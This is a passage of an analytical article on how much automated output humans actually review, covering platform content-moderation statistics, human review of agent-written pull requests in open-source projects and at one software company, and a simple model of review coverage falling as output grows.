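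Coverage may be much higher when measured by viewing time. A video that 10 million people watch can do more harm than one that 20 people watch, and the popularity rule directs moderators to the more popular video. The refunds company likewise concentrated on its contract changes.

Judging by the removal rates, uploads roughly doubled between the second quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while the number of removed videos barely changed. Users may have broken the rules less often, or the filter may have missed more violations. Removal counts can't be used to distinguish these explanations, but a random sample of the videos that stayed up, similar to the lawyers' elusion test, could be.

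In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed 12.8 million items and restricted another 60.7 million, for example by keeping them out of recommendations. The 49% automated share covers only the removals, which were about one in six of these actions.

An error rate measured against all content can stay tiny while wrongful removals double. Meta estimates in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes. Meta also reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in late 2025.

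### Precision without recall

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its software's enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, a measure called precision. Software made about 105 million removals in that period, so about 2.5 million were wrong if the same rate applies to them. As in document review, precision does not measure what the software missed. A platform can even raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases and letting more of the others through.

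Recall is the figure that would show the misses. The common format requires it, and Trujillo and colleagues collected what the platforms reported:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

TikTok's recall equals its automated share of removals, 93.8%, which is probably not a coincidence. If TikTok counted only posts that software or a person had acted against, recall would be the share of those violations that software found first, and violations that neither found would not lower the figure.

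The accuracy figure supports this reading. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a harmless post alone. If the count contains no harmless posts that the software left alone, accuracy depends only on the other two figures:

1 ÷ accuracy = 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1

With TikTok's numbers this gives 91.7%, and rounding can explain the difference from the reported 91.8%. If TikTok had included the billions of harmless videos its software let through, accuracy would have been well above 99%, because violations are a very small part of uploads.

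YouTube's figures show the opposite problem. Its software got 98.9% of decisions right but caught only about one violation in 700. Both can be true if about 1% of the posts counted broke the rules. Software that never removed anything would then also score 98.9%. The low catch rate may be partly due to YouTube's definitions, for instance if a video that software flags and a person removes counts as a miss.

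The precision, recall and accuracy that Snapchat reported cannot all come from one set of decisions. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. Perhaps the company averaged results from different countries or types of content. The platforms evidently calculate recall in different ways, so X's recall of 98.7% does not show that its filter is better than Facebook's, which has a reported recall of 52%.

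### Disagreements between the database and the reports

The database and the reports should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms with those platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. These are the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules:

| Platform | Database | Company's report |
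|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

X, formerly Twitter, labelled nearly all of its moderation decisions in the database as manual, although it made practically all of them on the day the post appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X's report, however, describes automated moderation and gives the software's precision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) recount in *Trading nuance for scale?* that researchers had already noticed the contradiction in 2023.

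X files statements only about illegal content, which partly explains the gap. It filed about 220,000 in the half-year, nearly all about synthetic media, compared with 20.9 million actions under its own rules. Even if people had made every X decision in the database, the manual label would cover only about 1% of X's moderation. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of data.

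A time series like TikTok's isn't possible for Meta because Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classified no statement in the database as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its database decisions partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation. The platforms do not agree on what "partly automated" means. Human coverage of Pinterest's restrictions would be about 99% if a person looked at every partly automated decision, and near zero if nobody looked at any of them.

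TikTok was more consistent about its degree of automation. It classified 91% of its statements as fully automated, close to the share in its report. But it sent statements late, with a median delay of 17.6 days, and sent none on 36 days. Sources also differ on volume for the same six months, with 112 million removals, 169 million statements and 259 million actions, though the last two presumably include restrictions short of removal.

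### Appeals as a partial check

Users can appeal a platform's decision, and the outcomes give some evidence about errors that doesn't come from the filter itself. In *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions and that platforms reversed 30% of them. As with insurance refusals, the people who appeal tend to have the strongest cases, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all restrictions were wrong.

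TikTok's early reports show how much the choice of denominator matters. In the last quarter of 2023 uploaders and advertisers lodged 1.59 million appeals, and TikTok reversed 945,000 decisions, or 59%. TikTok warned against comparing these numbers because some appeals carry over between periods, but the median appeal took under five hours, so few can have carried over. In the same report, TikTok listed 98.6% accuracy for its software, defined as the share of decisions that stood. The two figures are compatible because users appealed only about 2% of removals and restrictions, and a wrong decision that nobody appeals counts as accurate.

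That accuracy figure had been about 94% in the previous report. TikTok had since widened the calculation to include restrictions, which outnumbered removals by almost five to one. The improvement may therefore be due more to the new definition than to better software.

Appeals work less well for posts that stay up. In that quarter, people filed 221,000 appeals against TikTok's decisions not to act on posts they had reported, and TikTok took down 13,000 items (6%) as a result. A missed violation often harms people who never see the post or don't know they can complain.

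Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, sees a different selection of cases. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its staff could examine the content in 2,907 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The rate was 52% for posts that a platform had removed, 63% for posts it had left up, and 70% for posts it had kept after users reported them as hate speech. These rates can't be applied to ordinary posts, because organised groups supplied many of the disputes in the busiest month and people who take a complaint this far probably choose clear cases. They do show that some serious violations stay online after being reported.

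The Centre decided another 7,378 cases, mostly account suspensions, in users' favour by default because it did not receive the content from the platforms. Including them would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but nobody examined the content in those cases. Access to appeals may also be uneven between platforms. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's channels for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions do not meet the act's requirements.

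### The case for automation

Software can act on a post before other users see it. On TikTok, a new video is visible only to its uploader while the software checks it. Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that manual moderation often took longer than automated moderation. Part of the difference arises because TikTok reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations and sends cases that need more thought to people. But with 35 billion uploads a quarter, most videos would realistically get no check before publication without fast automated checks.

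TikTok says automation also reduces the number of distressing videos its moderators see and leaves them more time for misinformation, hate speech and harassment, where context matters. Moderators now take part in about a million fewer removals a month than in 2023, which fits that claim. However, the remaining cases may be harder to judge, and a smaller team has to handle them.

A low human share of removals can also understate how much of the removed content a person has judged. Platforms store a digital fingerprint of a banned video, such as terrorist propaganda, and software removes copies as people upload them. If a moderator bans one video and software removes 9,999 copies, software made 99.99% of the removals even though a person judged the content. Reviewing the copies would add very little. TikTok's published totals combine such copies with new videos that only a model has judged.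 A human check would be most likely to find a mistake among the new videos.

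## Public records of code review in open-source projects

Human review is easier to measure in open-source software than on TikTok. Many open-source projects work in public on GitHub, which records who proposed, commented on and approved each change, and when someone merged it. Researchers have used these records to study whether people still review code that AI agents write. Their estimates of the share of agent-written pull requests that humans review range from 16% to about 88%, depending on what they count.

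### Agent-written changes in popular projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. They recorded whether each pull request had any review comments and whether these came from people, AI reviewers or both. For comparison, they looked at the projects for which their dataset also had pull requests written by people. The shares below come from their counts.

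| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human taking part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

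The overall rates of human participation, 15.9% for agent-written pull requests and 30.8% for human-written ones, come from different sets of projects, so they don't show that people look at agents' code half as often as at each other's. In the repositories common to both sets, people took part in about 30% of agent-written pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. In the other repositories, they took part in only 10% of the 23,980 agent-written ones. Many of those repositories may be one-person projects with no second developer to ask, though Duma and colleagues did not test this or adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

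In the shared repositories, humans were the only reviewers on 16.5% of human-written pull requests and 5.7% of agent-written ones. Across all repositories, 28% of the 11,118 human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing style check. In the shared repositories, the share was 26%, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests.

A command is weak evidence of review. "Fix the date format in the export function" suggests that the person read the code, but "run the tests again" does not, and both count as human participation. Comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) also count, because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate them from detailed criticism. The 30% is therefore closer to nominal coverage than to effective coverage.

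### The effect of weighting

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. They counted only merged pull requests and separated out accounts that merged at least 300 in any quarter. There were 42 of these bulk accounts, many belonging to project members.

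The review rate for pull requests with no detected AI use was steady at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The rate for bulk accounts was about 50% in early 2024 and below 30% from February 2026 on. The table gives the rates for June 2026, calculated in three ways.

| | Every pull request counted once | Repositories weighted by core contributors | Every pull request counted once, 332 repositories active throughout |
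|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| AI-assisted | 71.2% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| Bulk accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% | 43.6% |

When every pull request counts equally, a repository that merges 5,000 changes has 50 times the influence of one that merges 100. For the middle column, Bodkin and colleagues calculated a rate for each repository and weighted it by the number of regular contributors. This weighting eliminates the gap between AI-assisted and other changes, so the low rates must come mostly from repositories that merge many AI-assisted changes per developer.

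The weighted rate is better for judging whether developers in general treat AI-assisted changes differently, and it suggests that they don't. The unweighted rate is better for judging how much code projects merged without review, because a handful of projects that merge thousands of unread changes hardly affect the weighted rate, even though other software may depend on that code.

Almost the whole decline in review coverage came from 42 bulk accounts, whose share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to about 15%. Across all three groups, coverage fell from about 76% in early 2024 to about 68% in June 2026, but without the bulk accounts it went from 77.5% to 77.1%. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote their code. A person might skip review of thousands of routine version updates for good reasons. In the 332 repositories that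 were active throughout, the bulk accounts' review rate was 43.6%, much higher than across all repositories, so part of the fall in their overall rate reflects which projects entered the data.

### Fewer comments per line

In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines on pull requests without detected AI use. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on such pull requests (46% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.44 on AI-assisted ones (36% of that rate).

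Much of that fall comes from longer pull requests. The average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, and the average AI-assisted one had about 770 in June 2026. Comments per pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a drop of a quarter rather than a half. AI-assisted pull requests received a similar number, 1.11.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, AI-assisted |
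|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers left fewer comments per line and per pull request as pull requests grew longer. The drop per line exaggerates the loss of attention if the extra lines are in software-generated files, which Bodkin and colleagues include in their count. The drop per pull request understates it, because longer changes should take more attention to check.

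Outside the bulk accounts, only 20–26% of merged pull requests had a human comment attached to a line of code, though nearly 80% had a formal human review. Most reviews must therefore have been approvals without a line comment. Some of those reviewers may have written a general remark instead, which Bodkin and colleagues did not count. Substantive review, meaning at least one human comment, therefore covered between a quarter and three quarters of these pull requests.

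### Coverage and independence

Agarwal and colleagues collected the histories of 2,860 repositories that each had at least ten stars and contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, about 12% had none, slightly less than the 14% for human-written ones.

A pull request counts as covered here even if its author is the only person in the discussion. For agent-written code, the author is the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore separate coverage (whether any person took part) from independence (whether someone other than the author did). The next table averages across projects over the whole period. Its shares of pull requests without review are higher than 12% and 14% because small projects count as much as large ones and, for agents, because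 it includes the early months.

| Who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Review coverage is similar for agent-written code (65.5%) and human-written code (69.5%), but independent review is less common for agent-written code (25.4%) than for human-written code (48.0%). Counting the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer would raise the 25.4% to 65.5%.

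Among agent-written pull requests that were reviewed, the share examined only by the developer responsible for them fell only modestly over the period. Most of the improvement therefore came from more pull requests getting some human attention, rather than from more colleagues reviewing them. The developer's own check may be enough for a small fix, but if that developer leaves, nobody else may know how the code works.

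Projects also seem to choose which changes to check. Among projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests were not reviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. Reviewing bug fixes first seems sensible because a faulty test can't break the product directly, but developers rely on tests to catch errors in code that nobody reads. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the tests may then miss the error.

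Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less over time. Both could be true, since more pull requests could get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

### What the records leave out

A person can read a change and approve it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count such a pull request as unreviewed because it has no comments, while Bodkin and colleagues count it as reviewed because it has a formal approval. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between their coverage figures of 30% and 71–79%. If Bodkin and colleagues had required a comment on a line of code, their figure would have been 20–26%.

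The two groups of researchers also use different totals. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed rejections in the same 33,596 pull requests that Duma and colleagues used, so that total includes proposals nobody accepted. Closing a hopeless proposal after a glance lowers the 15.9%, although no unreviewed code reaches users. Bodkin and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues count only merged changes, which suits the question of which changes people accept.

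Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Respondents mostly did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. They said that before reviewing one, they looked for a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. If these were missing, they might postpone the pull request or pass it to someone else, and GitHub would record only a delay or nothing at all. These are self-reports, and respondents may be less careful in practice.

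Siddiq and colleagues found that the roughly 4% of agent-written pull requests that concerned security took longer to merge and were merged less often than others, and they interpreted this as a sign of closer review. It may be, but a pull request that waits three days in a queue and then gets a two-minute look takes as long to merge as one that somebody studies for three days.

The records also miss much of the AI use. Bodkin and colleagues detected it from labels that coding tools leave in a change, the accounts of known agents, and the names agents give to their working copies of the code. They found these signs in about 17% of pull requests from April to June 2026. That is a minimum for AI use, because some tools leave no label and a common way of merging code erases labels. The group without detected AI use must therefore contain some AI-assisted work. If a third of that group in June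 were AI-assisted and had the same 71.2% review rate as the detected cases, the rate for the rest would be 82.6%. The gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other work would then be about 11 points instead of under 8.

A developer may also have read every line in an editor before opening the pull request, or discussed the change with a colleague in a private chat. All three groups of researchers warn that their figures describe recorded activity, which can overstate or understate how closely people read the code.

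### Whether coverage predicts defects

Low coverage is a problem only if review would have prevented errors. A 2014 study of three open-source projects linked low coverage to extra defects. The projects were Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, and VTK and ITK, two libraries for processing scientific and medical images. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh extended the analysis of the same projects to reviewers' expertise in the relevant part of the code and found that it was also significantly linked to quality.

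Mockus (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on data from the Chrome browser and found weaker results. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which variables the model included. Models that left out review fitted the defects as well or better. Earlier defects, module size and measures of who had written the code were most strongly related to later defects.

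Mockus also used Bayesian networks, models that separate direct from indirect links between variables, and found no direct link between review and defects after release. Changes without review discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files go on to have more. More discussion of those files would therefore not necessarily reduce defects.

If maintainers mostly review the riskiest changes, public records can make review look harmful even when it works. Suppose a project has 1,000 risky changes, 10% of them defective, and 1,000 routine changes, 1% of them defective. Maintainers review 900 of the risky changes and 100 of the routine ones, and review halves the number of defective changes. About 4.6% of the reviewed changes would still be defective, compared with 1.9% of the unreviewed ones.

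| | Changes | Defects after release | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 45.5 | 4.6% |
| Not reviewed | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |

Reviewed changes have more than twice the defect rate of unreviewed ones, even though review prevented about as many defects as remained in them. An analyst can correct for this only by knowing which changes were risky, and maintainers seldom record why they were worried about a change.

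Evidence on AI-written code is more limited. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code. Their changes to agent-written code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, which was not true of human-written code. Developers may modify agent-written code less because it works or because they avoid touching code they don't understand. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which code quality did not explain why maintainers merged some agents' work without comment. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests did more follow-up work of every kind, but not disproportionately more bug fixing.

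None of these comparisons is between agent-written changes that a person reviewed and similar ones that no person reviewed. A project could make that comparison by randomly choosing which low-risk agent-written changes to review, then counting the defects found later in each group. It would need about 900 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 5% to 2.5%. That is less than a fifth of the AI-assisted pull requests that Bodkin and colleagues counted in June 2026.

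## A software company that doubled its code output

Public records contain only traces of AI use, so they don't show when a particular developer started using AI or how much more code that person then produced. A company's internal logs show both. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, first published in July 2026 by Hao He and colleagues, uses such logs and the code review history of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

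In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling productivity through AI within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for work created by AI, compared with almost none before the email.

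### Comparing developers with their earlier selves

The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, which removes the effect of events common to everyone, such as a holiday season.

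Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 (up 30%) after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started using it go from 20 to 22 (up 10%). The estimated effect of AI is 1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18, or an increase of about 18%. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started in different months. The method works only if adopters weren't already speeding up before they adopted. The researchers checked this month by month and found no such trend.

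Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. It reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage levels, and about twice its earlier level after nine months with the tools. The date of the order itself made little difference. Without adjustment, the average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month in January–April 2025 to 43 in April 2026.

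The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the average effect ranges from about 14% to about 42% depending on the statistical method. Of the 113 developers the researchers treated as never having used AI, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Counting them as non-users probably makes the estimated effect too small.

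The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase in output.

This careful design applies to output, not to the company-wide review figures, which are simple trends over time. They show that human review declined as AI use grew, but they can't rule out other causes, such as a change in review policy that would have happened anyway.

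### More changes than reviewers could read

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Output per developer also doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown to about 1.5 times its earlier level too. The ratio of reviewers to authors therefore stayed about the same, and reviewers had more to read because each author submitted twice as much.

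The increase was larger when measured in lines of code. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026, or 2.4 times as many.

The baselines for these figures differ:

| Measure | Start | End | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 | January–April 2025 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 | January–April 2025 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% | Not dated |
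| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% | Not dated |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% | Not dated |
| Share with silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | Not dated |
| Merged pull requests with a written human comment | about 48% | about 21% | Highest point before the June 2025 order |

The paper gives a date for the volume baseline but not for the starting point of the first four shares, so a reader can't work out exactly how many months the decline took. For substantive review, 39% to 21% is a fairer comparison than 48% to 21%, because the 48% in the last row comes from a peak and covers only merged pull requests.

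Human review coverage fell by 21 points, and about 18 of those points were substantive reviews, meaning reviews with a written comment. Among the pull requests that still had a human reviewer, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to about 31%.

If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of pull requests without human review grew ninefold while coverage fell by less than a quarter. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 would have had no human review. By the end, the 100 had grown to 310, and 99 of those had no human review.

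### How the company kept pace

The company relied first on review bots, AI programs that read a pull request and leave comments. The bots overtook human reviewers in coverage within months of the order. They wrote about half of all comments on pull requests.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of reviewers at a large multinational company, somewhat overstates this case by citing it as one in which AI review largely replaced human review. If 84% of pull requests had an automated review and 68% had a human one, at least 52% had both, and between 16% and 32% had only an automated review.

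Human reviews also became thinner. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Individual reviewers showed the same pattern when compared before and after they started using AI. An approval without comment is as ambiguous as a low refusal rate, and here it has another innocent explanation, since a bot may already have raised the points the reviewer would have made.

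Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review followed by automatic approval. It also deploys code automatically, so a change approved this way can reach customers without anyone except its author reading it, and the author may have had an agent write it.

These measures shortened the overall wait because fewer pull requests went through careful review, which had not become faster, so the shorter wait did not mean the backlog had cleared. The researchers tracked the time within which nine out of ten merged pull requests were finished, counted from the first saved piece of work. It climbed through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

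Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. According to *Level Up!*, AI handles low-level problems, which lets human reviewers concentrate on other things, but it also adds to their workload and leads to shallow review. The study has no comparable coverage figures, so it doesn't show whether the decline was as steep.

### AI-labelled code got the same coverage

After the order, people were about as likely to review pull requests with the AI label as those without it. He and colleagues compared pull requests of both kinds by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the probability of a human review differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Coverage fell for both kinds of work across the company.

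This leaves open whether AI caused the fall. Reviewers swamped by AI-written changes would have less time for other pull requests too, and a comparison within one month can't detect a cause that affects them all. The comparison is also weakest when AI use is highest, because by April 2026 only about one pull request in ten lacked the label. The company attaches the label itself, and the researchers could not check how.

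Labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code and did not find it buggier. The extra comments support that interpretation better than the extra time does, since the time to merge also includes periods when nobody is reviewing the code.

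The higher comment count on labelled code is compatible with the overall decline in commenting, because it is relative to other code from the same month, while the fall from 39% to 21% is between different dates. Reviewers in March 2026 could comment a little more on labelled code than on other code and still comment far less on both than they had a year or two earlier.

If AI-written changes needed no more revision than others, reviewers probably struggled mainly with the number and length of the changes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will usually overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too advanced for experts to understand. Review coverage held up better in the open-source projects they studied, except among accounts that merged in bulk.

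### Merges, reverts and later fixes

None of the quality measures got clearly worse. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests, so the extra work went into the product. The merge rate is a weak test of quality, though, because the same overloaded reviewers decide what to merge.

Developers submitted more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, but reverts fell slightly as a share of the total because pull requests overall grew faster. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted about 1.4 times as many reverts a month as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

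The study also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo earlier changes. This rate depends on how developers go about undoing changes. It is not evidence that AI-written code lasts longer, because it does not measure whether anyone later undid the labelled changes.

The test of follow-up fixes comes closer to measuring defects. For each pull request merged after the order, the researchers checked whether its author submitted a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests on average, and 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled ones. But authors were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature after AI-labelled work. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.3 points, well within chance, and the 14-day result was similar. The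 extra fixes therefore don't show that the AI-labelled code was worse, because these authors were busier in general.

A fix followed nearly half of all pull requests, so most of these fixes probably had nothing to do with the change before them. The test also counts only fixes by the original author, so it misses faults that a colleague or an on-call engineer repaired. It misses faults that surfaced a month later too.

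The most concerning result is the researchers' estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features (2.1 times). Developers may have used AI to clear old bugs that nobody had had time to fix, or the larger volume of code may have contained more bugs. AI tools also tend to give pull requests more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify in the data, though this did not explain the whole difference. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, which could have settled the question.

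He and colleagues conclude that there was no acute collapse in quality, but they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly. Their measures cover a short period and miss unreported defects, service failures, and code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers may also have chosen safer tasks for AI, which would make labelled work look better in comparisons with unlabelled work. If quality did hold, the bots may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human comments may have prevented few defects. The company's data don't show which explanation is right, though the second would fit Mockus's finding of no direct link between review and defects after release.

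The results also come from one firm, which was eager to use AI, had unlimited tool budgets and kept many new repositories. Output rose most in repositories created since 2022, and the gain in older ones was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers therefore regard their estimated productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. A company with mostly old code might increase its output less and so put less pressure on its reviewers, but it might also have fewer people who know the code well enough to review it.

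### Setting targets for review

The company's chosen metric, merged pull requests, captured the doubling of output but not the loss of review. The researchers recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth alongside any target for output, decide in advance what automated review may approve without a human, and monitor what people stop reading.

Meta has built a system around the second piece of advice. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which approves and merges some changes of low to medium complexity without a human reviewer. A change must first pass eligibility rules, a risk score, a review by a language model and fixed automatic checks. The eligibility rules differ for human-written and AI-generated code. Riskier changes go to people, which makes this another case of exception-based review. Meta reports that changes spend 35% less time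 in review.

If the company in the study set a target only for review coverage, reviewers could meet it by approving more changes without comment, as they already did for about half of all pull requests. A target for comments would better measure how deeply people review, but reviewers could also add comments just to meet it. A company would learn more by having a second engineer carefully re-read a random sample of changes that people approved without comment, and another of changes that only a bot reviewed.

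## A model of review falling behind output

The software company's pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by nearly half. A short formula connects these figures and gives an estimate of how fast coverage falls wherever output grows faster than review.

### Coverage and its half-life

Let *V* be the number of outputs in a period, *N* the number of reviewers, and *r* the number of outputs each reviewer can inspect to a stated depth. Reviewer capacity is *N·r*, and the most that reviewers can cover is

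coverage = the smaller of 1 and N·r ÷ V

Ten reviewers who can each read 50 letters a week can read 500 in total. That covers all of the week's letters if there are 400, half if there are 1,000 and a quarter if there are 2,000. The number each reviewer can read, *r*, depends on the depth of review. If a careful reading takes ten minutes and a skim takes 30 seconds, *r* is 20 times larger for skimming, so a comparison between two dates makes sense only if the depth is the same at both.

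Now suppose that volume grows at a steady rate *g* and capacity at a slower steady rate *k*. Once volume exceeds capacity, coverage shrinks by the same proportion every month, and it halves every

ln 2 ÷ (g − k)

If volume doubles every 7 months and capacity every 24, for example, coverage halves about every 10 months. With fixed capacity, *k* is zero and coverage halves each time volume doubles. The table starts with a team that has exactly enough capacity to review everything.

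| | Volume doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage after 1 year, fixed capacity | 12.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Coverage after 2 years, fixed capacity | 1.6% | 9% | 25% |
| Months until coverage is 10%, fixed capacity | 13 | 23 | 40 |
| Half-life if capacity grows 50% a year | 5 months | 11 months | 29 months |
| Coverage after 2 years if capacity grows 50% a year | 3.5% | 21% | 56% |

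Hiring reviewers slows the decline in coverage much more when output grows slowly. If volume doubles every year, adding 50% more review capacity annually lengthens the time coverage takes to halve from 12 months to 29. If volume doubles every four months, the same hiring lengthens it only from four months to five. To keep full coverage while volume doubles every seven months, a company would need to multiply its review capacity by 3.3 each year.

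Steady growth in output is an assumption and may not last. At the software company, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose from under $2 in July 2025 to about $20 in April 2026. If a company stopped increasing this spending, its output might level off. Coverage would then stop falling, but it would not recover until review capacity grew.

### A test on the software company

If each of the company's reviewers had inspected the same number of pull requests as before, every kind of coverage should have fallen to 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or 48%, of its earlier level.

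| Share of pull requests with | Start | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written human comment | 39% | 19% | 21% |
| Any human review | 89% | 43% | 68% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | 24% | about 47–50% |

The prediction is close for commented reviews but 25 points too low for human review of any kind. Approvals without comments, which can take seconds, account for nearly all of that gap. The formula therefore describes review at a fixed depth reasonably well, but it fails for nominal coverage because reviewers can raise *r* by looking less closely.

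The baselines may not match, because *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* gives no date for the 39%. If it comes from early 2024, the 48% ratio is the wrong one to apply. Multiplying that ratio by the peak among merged pull requests, which is also 48%, gives a prediction of 23%, compared with 21% observed, but that peak has no exact date either.

Even if the dates matched, the model would be fitted to only one firm at two points in time. Any other cause that halved the share of commented reviews would fit equally well, such as review bots raising the points people used to raise. A stronger test would compare teams within the company. If the model is right, the share of commented reviews should have fallen most in teams whose pull requests per reviewer grew most. Data from the public projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied can't show whether the model is right without a count of active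 reviewers in each period.

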